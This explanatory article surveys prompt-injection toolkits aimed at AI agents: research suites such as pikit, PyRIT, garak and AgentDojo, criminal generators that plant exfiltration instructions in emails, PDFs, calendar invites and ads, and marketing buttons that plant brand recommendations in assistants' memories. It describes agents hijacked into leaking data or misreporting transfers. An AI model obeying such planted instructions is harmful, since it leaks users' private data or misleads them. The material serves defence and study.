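# Prompt-injection toolkits and the threat they pose to AI agents with tool access

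## What is a prompt-injection toolkit, and why are AI agents exposed to it?

A prompt-injection toolkit is software that writes hidden instructions for AI agents, places them in ordinary-looking content such as emails, web pages or files, or tests how agents respond to them. Security researchers build these toolkits to measure how easily an outsider can hijack an agent. Some businesses use simpler ones to get AI assistants to recommend their products, and criminals have begun to advertise their own. All of these toolkits exploit the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as text through the same channel, and nothing in the model reliably keeps the two apart.

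### How an agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it can only produce more text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a mailbox, a browser or a payment service. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that the term has no settled definition, but its working description is close to the one here. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, feeds it text, carries out the tool calls it writes, and keeps track of the steps.

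*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual agent loop. The loop starts with a system message in which the developer sets out the agent's role and lists its tools, followed by the user's task. The model then reasons in text about the situation, names a tool and the details to pass to it, and gets the result back as more text. It repeats these steps, using each new result, until the task is complete or some limit stops it. A useful agent therefore reads a lot of untrusted content, meaning anything that neither its user nor its developer wrote.

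At every step, the harness joins the system message, the user's messages and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens. Only special markers separate the user's message from a tool's result, and the same machinery processes everything. Developers train models to rank the system message and the user above whatever a tool returns. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the trained model refuses in most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of. Training makes the model more likely to follow this ranking but doesn't guarantee that it will.

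The term "prompt injection" is older than most AI agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence into French, would abandon the translation if the sentence contained a contrary instruction. The software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection. (A Twitter user had come up with the same phrase that May.) In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form and the site's careless code pastes them into its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database cannot run the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult,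 if not impossible, given the models' design at the time.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection is misleading. A database treats commands and data differently, so a good fix only has to enforce a distinction that already exists. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. He doubts that anyone can fully fix this weakness in a language model, though engineers can fix it in ordinary programs.

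Experiments on models' internals support this. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify a text's source largely by how the text sounds, even when its marker names a different source. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The company had launched a browser with a built-in agent two months earlier, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

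### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system's input to override the developer's system message. For example, a visitor to a shop's customer-service bot might try to make it reveal its private instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions in a place where agents are likely to look, and someone else's agent retrieves them while doing a legitimate task.

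*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023, when companies were just starting to connect chatbots to search engines and mailboxes. If an application retrieves outside text while it works, an attacker can plant instructions in that text without an account or any access to the model. Until then, people had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program, and they demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications they had built.

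Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak gets a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is typically the user. In an indirect injection, the user is typically the victim, and the action the attacker wants may be entirely ordinary, such as forwarding an email. Willison, who drew this distinction in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (2024), has since said that it matters in practice because developers who confuse the two tend to ignore injection, thinking that an embarrassing chatbot is the model vendor's problem.

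Specialists don't agree on what counts as prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum counts a user's attempt to override a system's guardrails as direct injection, though many people would call some of those attempts jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party, which excludes users who attack the system directly. Indirect injection matters more for agents with tools because anyone who can send an email can attempt it.

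### One email in an inbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent calls its mail tool and gets back twelve messages. Eleven are ordinary, but the twelfth is from a stranger who has included, among small talk, a request for any AI agent reading it to do something the user never asked for. The harness adds all twelve messages to the sequence, below the user's request, and the model writes its next step.

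The agent may well just summarise the twelve emails, perhaps remarking that one of them is odd. If it treats the stranger's sentence as an order, the possible harm depends less on the sentence's wording than on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read mail and answer its user can do no worse than give a bad summary, with a message left out or a false claim added, though that can still cause harm if the user acts on it. An agent that can also send mail without asking could forward private messages to the stranger. Sending private data to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage even if no data leaves.

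David C suggests estimating the risk by assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This gives an upper bound on the harm rather than a prediction, but it is the right measure for deciding which tools to connect. The Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that an injection with little effect on a tightly confined agent could leak data or change systems if the same agent had broad access to files and stored passwords.

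In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) condensed the data-theft case into a rule that much of the field now uses. An agent is open to theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The inbox agent meets all three conditions once it can send mail, because the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send mail to any address. Willison counts every tool that can make a web request as a way to communicate, so agents may have more of these than their owners notice.

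Removing any one of the three conditions blocks the theft. For the inbox, the Frontier Model Forum suggests letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders, limiting how much of the inbox it can reach, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that ignores unknown senders is little help to someone whose job is answering the public.

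The trifecta is also incomplete because it covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged that November in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts. He was discussing Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a guideline that puts the power to change things, such as overwriting a record, alongside the power to communicate. Willison welcomed the addition and pointed out that an agent exposed to untrusted content and able to change things can do harm even if it holds no private data. OpenAI's engineers use a looser pair of conditions that covers both data theft and harmful changes. The attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

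### Three kinds of toolkit

To inject a prompt, someone has to write an instruction and place it where an agent will read it. The instruction is called the payload, and the email, page or file that contains it is called the carrier. Toolkits automate the writing, the placement or both, and they fall into three kinds according to what their users want.

Researchers use test suites to find out which attacks work and which defences stop them. For example, Tencent Zhuque Lab's *pikit* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a researcher vary the style of the attack, the carrier and the defence independently. It runs the combinations against an agent and records what the agent does each time. The team built it this way because most combinations fail, so a tester who tries one attack in one carrier can easily miss the few that succeed.

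Some marketing tools target an AI assistant's memory, the facts and preferences that some assistants keep between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies using website buttons that offered an AI summary of the page but also sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its researchers identified 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all real businesses, and traced the practice to freely available tools. Microsoft, which sells email security, counted attempts and did not give a success rate, though it reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The method does not fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection, because the visitor submits the instruction by clicking the button but did not write it.

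Criminal tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that these tools were advertised on closed forums in 2026, but described the methods as still experimental.

A toolkit's code may not show whether it was built for testing or for attacks, because a program that inserts a payload into a document works the same way in both cases. Research suites, however, also tend to include a set of defences to try out and a procedure for scoring each attempt.

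### What a success rate measures

The score that researchers report is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (full successes ÷ valid attempts) × 100%

In Ying and colleagues' version, an attempt is a full success if the agent did what the attacker wanted. If the agent only discussed the planted text, or called the right tool with the wrong details, they count the attempt as partial and leave it out of the numerator. They exclude runs that crashed or timed out from the denominator.

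A success rate applies to a particular set of payloads, a particular agent and a particular defence, and it can change when any of these does. In the team's own tests, 19 of 315 attempts (6.03%) succeeded without any defence, and one of 315 (0.32%) succeeded with either of the two best defences. A single success is thin evidence, compatible with a true rate of almost zero or one approaching 2%. Nobody revised the attempts in response to the defence, and they all ran on one coding agent with one underlying model. On the other hand, the team had picked the nine combinations of attack and carrier that looked most dangerous in earlier screening, so a random selection would probably have scored lower even without a defence.

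A rate near 0.3% sounds like safety. Whether it is depends on volume. As a hypothetical case, suppose that attackers have planted payloads widely enough for agents to read one 100,000 times, and that 0.3% of those readings succeed:

0.003 × 100,000 = 300 successes

Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks because of this sort of arithmetic, and he calls that figure "very much a failing grade" in web security. The 300 agents would produce 300 bad summaries if they could only write summaries, but they may leak 300 inboxes if they could send mail on their own.

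However, the 100,000 has to count only readings of content that carries a payload. If agents read 100,000 emails and one in a thousand carries a payload, only 100 readings are dangerous, and the expected number of successes is 0.3. Estimating harm from a success rate requires knowing how common payloads are.

The same principle applies to repeated attempts against a single target. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. But real attempts probably aren't fully independent. A message that failed once will often fail again, so the true figure is probably lower for an attacker who sends the same text a hundred times. It may be higher for an attacker who learns from each failure.

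## What do openly published toolkits contain?

Most research toolkits combine a collection of attacks with software that runs them against a model or an agent and scores the results. The main ones are free to download. They differ in what they attack and what they count as a success, so their success rates are hard to compare.

### Inside pikit

Ying and colleagues gave pikit, Tencent's test suite, 13 ways of wording an attack. Some state the attacker's request plainly, while others imitate the structure of a conversation, disguise the text, bury it in other material or mimic an authority. The suite also covers 16 types of content that can carry an attack, including web pages, emails, calendar events, spreadsheets, log files and comments in source code.

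pikit can produce a carrier as plain text or as a real file. The difference matters because an agent doesn't read a spreadsheet or a PDF directly. Another program extracts the text first, and what it extracts may or may not include the payload.

Nine of pikit's defences are meant to prevent attacks by changing what the model reads, for instance by adding a warning or repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. All nine lowered the attack success rate, but none brought it to zero. Another three are detectors, which inspect the content before the model reads it and flag anything suspicious.

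For each combination, pikit gives the agent an ordinary task and saves the prompts, the agent's steps and a verdict of full success, partial success or failure. The number of runs grows quickly. In an earlier study of a comparable coding agent, members of the team covered the whole grid:

13 attacks × 16 carriers × 2 forms × 35 test cases = 14,560 combinations

That grid contains 416 combinations of attack, carrier and form. The team later tested its defences on nine of them, or about 2%.

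Keeping the wording and the carrier separate helps a tester see why an agent failed. Suppose an agent obeys an instruction in a calendar invitation but ignores a differently worded one on a web page. Either the wording or the carrier could explain the difference, so the tester swaps the two wordings. If every wording works in the invitation, the problem probably lies in how the agent handles its calendar, and the developer should start there. If one wording works in every carrier, removing the agent's access to the calendar won't help much.

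To test defences, pikit likewise matches each defended run with an undefended run of the same attack, carrier and test case, so the two differ only in the defence and the model's randomness. One pair proves little, but a few hundred give a usable comparison.

pikit has a couple of limits as a measuring instrument. Its simulated attacker writes everything in advance and can't see the agent's reasoning or revise the payload during a session. Researchers call this a static attack, as opposed to an adaptive attack, which someone revises against the particular defence it faces. A low rate in pikit is therefore evidence about static attacks only. The team also withheld the name of the model behind the agent it tested. Outsiders can rerun the software, but they can't repeat the published measurements.

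### PyRIT and garak

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, covers much more than prompt injection. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, started it in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. Microsoft released it publicly in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich et al., 2024) describes how the tool works. A test begins with a stock of prompts, which the tool can translate, rephrase or encode before sending them to the target. A scorer then evaluates the replies, and a database stores the whole exchange.

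PyRIT can also use a second language model as the attacker, which reads each reply and then writes another prompt. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT extracted the passwords from the first four of the ten levels of Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a secret word. Before Microsoft released its Phi-3 models, the red team spent six weeks testing them with PyRIT across 15 categories of harm, such as hate speech and phishing.

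garak is closer to a conventional security scanner. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a program that sends packets to a network and analyses the responses. Each garak "probe" sends a set of prompts aimed at a single weakness, and a matching "detector" examines the replies. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool now has more than 190 probes, for prompt injection, data leakage, misinformation and much else. By default it collects five replies to each prompt, since a model may refuse once and comply the next time.

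Both projects are active. The Microsoft team and outside contributors maintain PyRIT, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* page listed version 1.2.1 as of December 2026. NVIDIA and community volunteers maintain garak, and NVIDIA promises on its *garak* site to keep backing the project.

The main weakness of these toolkits for testing agents is that they were built around text input and output. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT could score what a model wrote about using a tool but could not observe whether an agent had used it. The evaluation came out in June, before the release of PyRIT 1.0 in July, so some of its criticisms may be out of date. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues left problems such as code execution and weak access controls out of garak's scope, but NVIDIA now says garak can test full applications with tools around the model.

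Microsoft has since built RAMPART, a separate framework for agents, on top of PyRIT. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes it as a way for engineers to write injection tests that run automatically whenever they change an agent. RAMPART inspects the agent's tool calls and their side effects. A developer can also repeat a test and require, for example, that the agent behave safely in at least 80% of runs.

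Repeating a test helps, but a small number of runs can still miss rare failures. A hypothetical agent that obeys a payload 3% of the time has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of passing all 20 of 20 independent runs. An 80% threshold is also far too lenient for an action such as a bank transfer.

### AgentDojo's simulated bank and mailbox

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers four simulated environments for testing agents that can take actions: an office with email, calendar and file storage; a Slack workspace for team messaging; a travel agency; and a bank. The data is invented, but the agent's tools can change it. If the agent sends an email, the email appears in the simulated mailbox.

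Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while text in the file containing the bill tells it to send money elsewhere. AgentDojo combines every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 629 pairs in the original version. *SecOPD* counts 949 in version 1.2.1, and the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct from the number of tasks and goals in the office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace:

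(40 × 14) + (16 × 9) + (20 × 7) + (21 × 5) = 949

All the growth came from eight new attacker goals in the office environment, so that environment now makes up 59% of the pairs and dominates any overall average.

AgentDojo measures the attack success rate and how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. Researchers need the task completion figures because an agent that does nothing also has an attack success rate of zero. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 recorded no successful attacks under its default instructions, but according to its logs it had often put off financial tasks pending more information. The experimenters had to instruct it to act on its own before they could measure its resistance properly.

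The Secure and Private AI Lab at ETH Zurich owns the original AgentDojo software. The US AI Safety Institute made an extended version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, and the UK government hosts another in its Inspect Evals collection. The same standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time on the original leaderboard and 31.4% of the time in the Inspect Evals version. The UK version uses different software to run the agent and keeps all tasks at version 1.2.1, and either difference may have contributed to the gap.

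### How to tell whether an attack worked

The method that takes the least computation to check whether an attack worked is searching the reply for telltale words. garak does this for some attacks and uses trained classifiers for others. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword detector catches only the failure its writer anticipated. PyRIT's scorers can apply fixed rules or use another language model to assess the reply, and the language model handles unexpected wording better.

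However, a reply is poor evidence of what an agent did. In the bank example, the agent might report that it paid the bill but not mention a second transfer to the attacker. It might also announce a transfer that never went through because it got the account number wrong. A judge that reads only the reply would get both cases wrong, but the list of transactions shows which transfers went through.

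AgentDojo therefore uses a short program for each goal that compares the environment before and after the run. The program always gives the same answer for the same result. Debenedetti and colleagues also had a second reason not to use a language model as judge, which was that a payload that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The most effective attacks would then be the most likely to go uncounted.

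pikit's default judge also follows fixed rules, but it accepts a weaker kind of proof. A run can count as a full success if the agent only outputs an agreed harmless word. The word shows that the agent took orders from the payload. It doesn't show that the agent would have leaked a password. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing a security code, so a rate based on harmless words may overstate the danger of more serious requests.

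Checking the final state can also miss harm. Some harms appear only in the agent's reply. For example, one attacker goal in the travel environment is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, which no booking or email would reveal. A check can also be too strict. Another travel goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often completed one part but never both, so the official attack success rate was 0%, even though leaking the user's details would be harmful without the booking. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on such yes-or-no criteria. *Render Before Reading* reports both a strict score and a looser one that counts attempts at the harmful action even when the agent got the details wrong.

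The tests can also be faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the planted text replaced the bill the user wanted to pay. No agent could have completed the task, so the benchmark made agents look less useful under attack than they were. A state check is still the best evidence for actions such as payments and emails, as long as someone also reads a sample of the logs.

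### The dispute over open release

Defenders need tests that they can repeat, because companies update their models frequently and an attack that failed against an agent last month may succeed after an update. Microsoft argues that the lessons of red-teaming tend to stay in reports on individual products, even though an injection that works on one system will often work on another with minor changes. Sharing the tests lets other developers check their own agents, and when Microsoft released PyRIT, it argued that sharing such resources "raises all boats", SecurityWeek reported.

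Derczynski and colleagues also argue that testers used to depend on code from individual research papers, which was hard to adapt, and on tips from Twitter and Discord. They designed garak so that security teams without machine-learning expertise could test a model too.

The toolkits' builders concede the main argument against releasing them, that they also save attackers work. Lopez Munoz and colleagues write that PyRIT "lowers the barrier to entry" for attacks, though they present this as a benefit to security researchers. They ask people to use it ethically, but its MIT licence doesn't restrict how they use it. Microsoft's red team also acknowledges in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that a more powerful tool, including PyRIT, can do more damage as well as more good. Debenedetti and colleagues accept that attackers could use AgentDojo to develop new injections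 but think the benefit of a reliable benchmark largely outweighs that risk.

Derczynski and colleagues go a little further and accept that attackers may gain at first. They expect security to improve over time as people report the weaknesses they find, because published exploits for ordinary software have motivated research on fixes. The argument is reasonable, but the precedent is weaker for prompt injection because a software company can usually patch a reported bug. If David C is right that developers may never fully fix a model's confusion between instructions and data, publishing an attack can prompt better training and tighter permissions without eliminating the vulnerability.

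How much work a toolkit saves an attacker depends on which part they use. A ready-made attack becomes less effective as developers train their models to resist it. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in nearly half of cases in 2024. In *AutoDojo* (2026), it succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro in fewer than 10% of cases without any defence and in none once the researchers had added a filter, though newly generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2%. The testing software stays useful because people can load new attacks into it.

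PyRIT also takes some skill to use. The Cloud Security Alliance found it hard for beginners, partly because users have to design the attack strategy themselves and many established models refuse to write attacks for them. These obstacles slow down inexperienced attackers, but also the small companies that open release is supposed to help. Microsoft now offers a graphical interface, which probably makes the tool easier for both groups to use.

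The US and UK institutes jointly developed stronger attacks for AgentDojo. According to Inspect Evals, these attacks are not public, although the environment and the standard attack are. This keeps the most useful material from attackers while letting developers run a basic test. However, a developer whose agent scores well on the public test can't tell how it would do against the stronger attacks, and outside researchers can't check the institutes' results. Partial publication still seems better than publishing everything or nothing, given how quickly the standard attack has become less effective.

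These projects don't show how often criminals reuse them. The papers on garak, PyRIT and AgentDojo treat misuse as a possibility and report no cases, and the pikit paper doesn't discuss it. The builders would also struggle to notice misuse, since anyone can run a downloaded copy privately. Rubin Lake's *PyRIT Assess* reports about 80,000 downloads of PyRIT in the 30 days to 30 September 2026, but a download count doesn't show who the users are or what they want. Microsoft caught businesses using freely available tools to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories, but those were marketing tools rather than research suites. Criminals also advertise their own injection generators, but similar features aren't enough to show that they copied a research toolkit.

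## Who sells or gives away injection tools, and who uses them?

Criminals rent out injection generators by the month, while marketers give away simpler tools to businesses that want to be recommended by AI assistants. The evidence that people use the free tools is much stronger. Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, but Proofpoint, which found the criminal generators, had not linked any attack to them by August 2026.

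### The generators on criminal forums

In July 2026, Proofpoint, which sells email security, published its findings from closed forums. Subscriptions to generators for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages started at about $150 a month. Proofpoint's researchers also published samples, so at least some of this software exists. They didn't say how many sellers or subscribers there were, and they didn't report testing the samples on a working agent.

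The sample email looks like a request for financial data, but it also contains text hidden from the recipient and visible to an agent processing the mailbox. Proofpoint confirmed that criminals were testing this technique, as researchers had predicted.

The sample PDF is an ordinary non-disclosure agreement with an added instruction to send the victim's spreadsheets to the attacker. Proofpoint called it debatable whether an agent would process the instruction as intended, because of its position in the file. The program that extracts the text for the agent might omit it. Proofpoint did not raise this doubt about the sellers' second method of placing text in PDFs.

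Proofpoint also ran the PDF through VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, and none flagged it. The only harmful thing in the file was a sentence, so the products had no malicious code to find. A clean antivirus scan is therefore poor evidence that a document is safe for an agent to read.

Criminals have for some time sent calendar invitations with links to fake login pages, but the victim had to click the link. The calendar generator removes that step. In Proofpoint's example, the payload is in the meeting's agenda, and the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it, so an agent summarising the week's meetings could read the payload without the victim doing anything. The payload contained instructions to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions themselves, which would make the attack harder to investigate.

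Criminals plan to use the web generator to put payloads in adverts that load on other people's pages, so they wouldn't have to persuade an agent to visit their own site. The sample advert contained a request for passwords stored in files on the user's computer, so it could work only on agents that can read those files as well as browse.

Proofpoint described the methods as experimental but "explicitly not hypothetical". In August its researchers told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, that attackers were still exploring and testing, and that they had found no specific attack using the tools. Proofpoint doesn't appear to have published an update since then. The company profits when customers worry about email, so its admission that it had found no attacks is more credible than a warning would have been. But an email from one of these generators may carry no mark of its origin, so Proofpoint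 could catch one and be unable to tell whether a subscriber generated it or someone wrote it by hand.

### Why most criminals still target people

Proofpoint notes that criminals have attacked AI systems less than many security leaders may have expected. It speculates that this is because criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. It expects more criminals to attack agents as businesses connect more agents to their systems.

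A hypothetical calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a criminal sends 100,000 emails and 0.1% of the recipients give away a password, which makes 100 victims. Suppose also that 5% of the recipients have an agent that can both read and send their mail, and that a payload succeeds against 0.3% of those agents:

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.003 = 15 victims

With these invented rates, deceiving people pays better. The two methods would produce equal numbers of victims only if a third of the recipients had such an agent, or if the payload worked on 2% of the agents instead of 0.3%. A single fraudulent payment could cover the $150 subscription many times over, so criminals probably care less about the price than about whether the tools work.

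The weakness in Proofpoint's explanation is that criminals can target both the person and the agent with one email, and adding a payload to an email they were going to send anyway takes almost no extra effort. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign of this sort that the security company Barracuda analysed. The email had a password-protected attachment, and opening it would have led to stolen credentials or malware. It also contained hidden instructions that could make the recipient's AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent.

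The injection in that campaign was another way of deceiving a person, so the continued success of phishing gives criminals a reason to use injections. They may add them to their existing scams well before they make agents the main target. Barracuda, which also sells email protection, didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino doesn't link it to the generators on the forums.

### What else the criminal AI market sells

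Injection generators seem to be a small part of the criminal trade in AI. Most of the services that security companies describe help criminals with tasks such as writing scam emails or malware, whereas an injection generator helps them attack someone else's AI system.

Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) covers services that the security company found on criminal forums and messaging channels in the first half of 2026. They include an uncensored chatbot from $8 a month, an AI assistant for hacking and card fraud at $100 a month, and a service that alters malware so antivirus products won't recognise it. Trellix also found a buyer offering between $0.50 and $35 for stolen login sessions to Claude, depending on the victim's plan and remaining allowance, and a seller offering a tool that feeds answers to job candidates during video interviews. None of these products plants instructions for other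 people's agents to follow.

Rapid7, another security company, describes a similar market in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), made up mainly of jailbroken versions of ordinary models, stolen AI accounts and deepfake services for fooling identity checks. The report warns that businesses' own agents are becoming targets, but it lists no injection generators among the products on sale. Sophos' *AI in the underground* doesn't mention any either. Sophos researchers found criminals trading access to AI models, swapping jailbreaks and advertising voice bots for telephone fraud.

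These reports can't show what share of the market injection tools make up, because each company chose examples rather than trying to count everything on sale. Proofpoint was looking for injection tools and found some. Most likely, the trade exists but is small enough for a general survey of criminal AI to miss.

The reports also give reasons to distrust the adverts. According to Rapid7, many services are short-lived or deceptive, and some are public models that sellers have repackaged at inflated prices. ThreatDown (2026), also a security company, found that some sellers take the money and disappear. It considers genuine criminal models, trained from scratch on malicious data, extremely rare. The $8 chatbot's operator claims to have built one, but Trellix couldn't verify this. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* likewise found at the end of 2025 that the market for criminal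 chatbots was consolidating around jailbreak services.

Sophos found that some forum members discouraged others from relying on AI, and some worried that it would take away their paid work writing malware. It also saw sellers add AI features to established hacking tools and advertise those features, though they mostly added convenience. An injection generator could attract buyers in the same way, whether or not its payloads work, because AI agents are in the news.

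Repeat business would be better evidence of demand than an advert. Trellix saw a series of updates, a public review and a dispute over customer support within five weeks for the service that disguises malware, so somebody had evidently bought it. Proofpoint mentions no reviews or complaints about the injection generators, so it is unclear whether they have any paying customers. Their sellers ask $150 a month, but an asking price doesn't show that anyone pays it, and Rapid7 cautions that prices in this market are volatile.

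Even working criminal software may see little use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples that involved AI for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Only 12, about 3%, had turned up on computers running the company's protection software. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or submissions from researchers. The sample covers malware rather than injection tools, and Unit 42 can see only its own customers' machines, but the finding is still a reason not to treat the number of tools in existence as a measure of attacks.

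### "Summarize with AI"

The best evidence that people use injection tools comes from marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of website buttons, usually labelled "Summarize with AI", designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory.

The buttons work because most of the big AI assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a prompt already filled in. A visitor who clicks the button is taken to their own assistant, with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks about something else and has probably forgotten the button.

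This route avoids an obstacle that the criminal generators face, because the button's prompt arrives as the user's own message, which models are trained to rank above anything in an email or a web page. Its request also looks ordinary, since the memory is meant to store preferences. A payload in an email has to get an agent to follow a stranger's instructions and do something its user would plainly object to.

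The 50 prompts that Microsoft found in email links came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law and recipe websites. One of the companies sold security products. Most of the prompts were instructions for the assistant to treat the company as an authority, but the most aggressive ones were meant to store a complete sales pitch. One promoted a web address that people could easily mistake for a well-known site's.

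The count probably misses many companies, because a button can sit on a web page without its link ever being sent in an email. But it also doesn't measure how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. In Microsoft's demonstration of the method, an assistant saved a fictional website in its memory as a trusted source. The effect of the 50 real prompts varied between assistants, and Microsoft gave no success rate for them. In several cases, previously reported behaviour could no longer be reproduced, and Microsoft mentions this alongside the protections it has added to its own assistant, Copilot.

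The harm is also unmeasured. Microsoft describes two invented cases, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier on a planted recommendation and a parent gets a misleading answer about whether a game is safe for a child. These are plausible enough to justify caution, particularly since several of the real prompts promoted health and financial websites, but Microsoft documented no user who made a bad decision this way.

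### CiteMET and the case for it

The free tools that Microsoft identified include CiteMET, a software package whose name stands for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". The method came from a marketer whose websites were losing visitors from Google. Yesilyurt (2025), in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, presented AI share buttons as a successor to social media share buttons. He suggested, for example, that shops promote them before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already remember the brand when asked what to buy.

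Yesilyurt published a free link generator and a plugin for WordPress, the software behind many websites. Three days later, in *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), he reported that hundreds of people had responded and that teams had started testing the method. He also said he had not sold any consulting services for it.

He offered charts of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as evidence that the method worked. He didn't compare pages that had the buttons with similar pages that lacked them, so the charts can't show whether planting a memory made any difference. Some of the visitors may simply have clicked a button, read the summary and followed the assistant's link back to the page. He expected few people to click, and he acknowledged that the method had trouble with the free version of ChatGPT and that websites would still need to rank well in ordinary search engines.

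The CiteMET package comes from LLMrefs, a company whose main product tracks how brands appear in AI search results. LLMrefs' *citemet* supports eight AI services and advises businesses to explicitly ask the assistant to remember their brand. Its list of "real results" refers to the original CiteMET research and gives no figures. LLMrefs has a commercial reason to give the package away, because businesses that try it may want to measure its effect. Berry (2025), in *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, recommends measuring it by tracking the brand's visibility in AI search.

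People disagree about whether these tools count as attack software. Microsoft classes the practice as memory poisoning and compares it to adware, which shows people advertising they never agreed to. The person behind CiteMET replied that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive, according to de Wet (2026), in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*. This defence has some merit, because the visitor chooses to click and can read the prompt in the link by hovering over the button. Many of Yesilyurt's own examples also request only a summary or a comparison and don't alter the memory.

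However, most visitors won't inspect a link before clicking it, and the button's label mentions only the summary, not the memory. A business could label its button "Summarise this page and save us as a trusted source", but few visitors would click it, which suggests that the method depends on people not noticing the second half of the request.

Other promoters have gone further than buttons. In *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, Drimel (2026) described a jailbreak bundle for OpenAI's coding agent that also changes the agent's standing instructions to make it advertise another company's AI service.

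### Comparing the two markets

| | Criminal generators | Free marketing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Price | From about $150 a month | Nothing |
| Customers | Members of closed criminal forums, number unknown | Ordinary businesses, of which Microsoft found 31 |
| Goal | Stealing data and passwords | Getting assistants to cite and recommend a brand |
| Evidence of use | Adverts and samples, but no attack that Proofpoint could tie to the tools by August 2026 | 50 prompts in 60 days of links from email traffic |
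| Evidence of success | No published tests | Effects that varied by assistant, with no success rate |

Part of the difference in evidence arises because marketing tools are easier to observe than criminal ones. A marketing prompt has to name the company it promotes, and the whole prompt is in the link, so Microsoft could give its customers a simple keyword search to find more of them. A criminal can hide the payload and send the stolen data to an address that can't be traced back to them. The figures therefore don't prove that businesses use injection tools more than criminals do.

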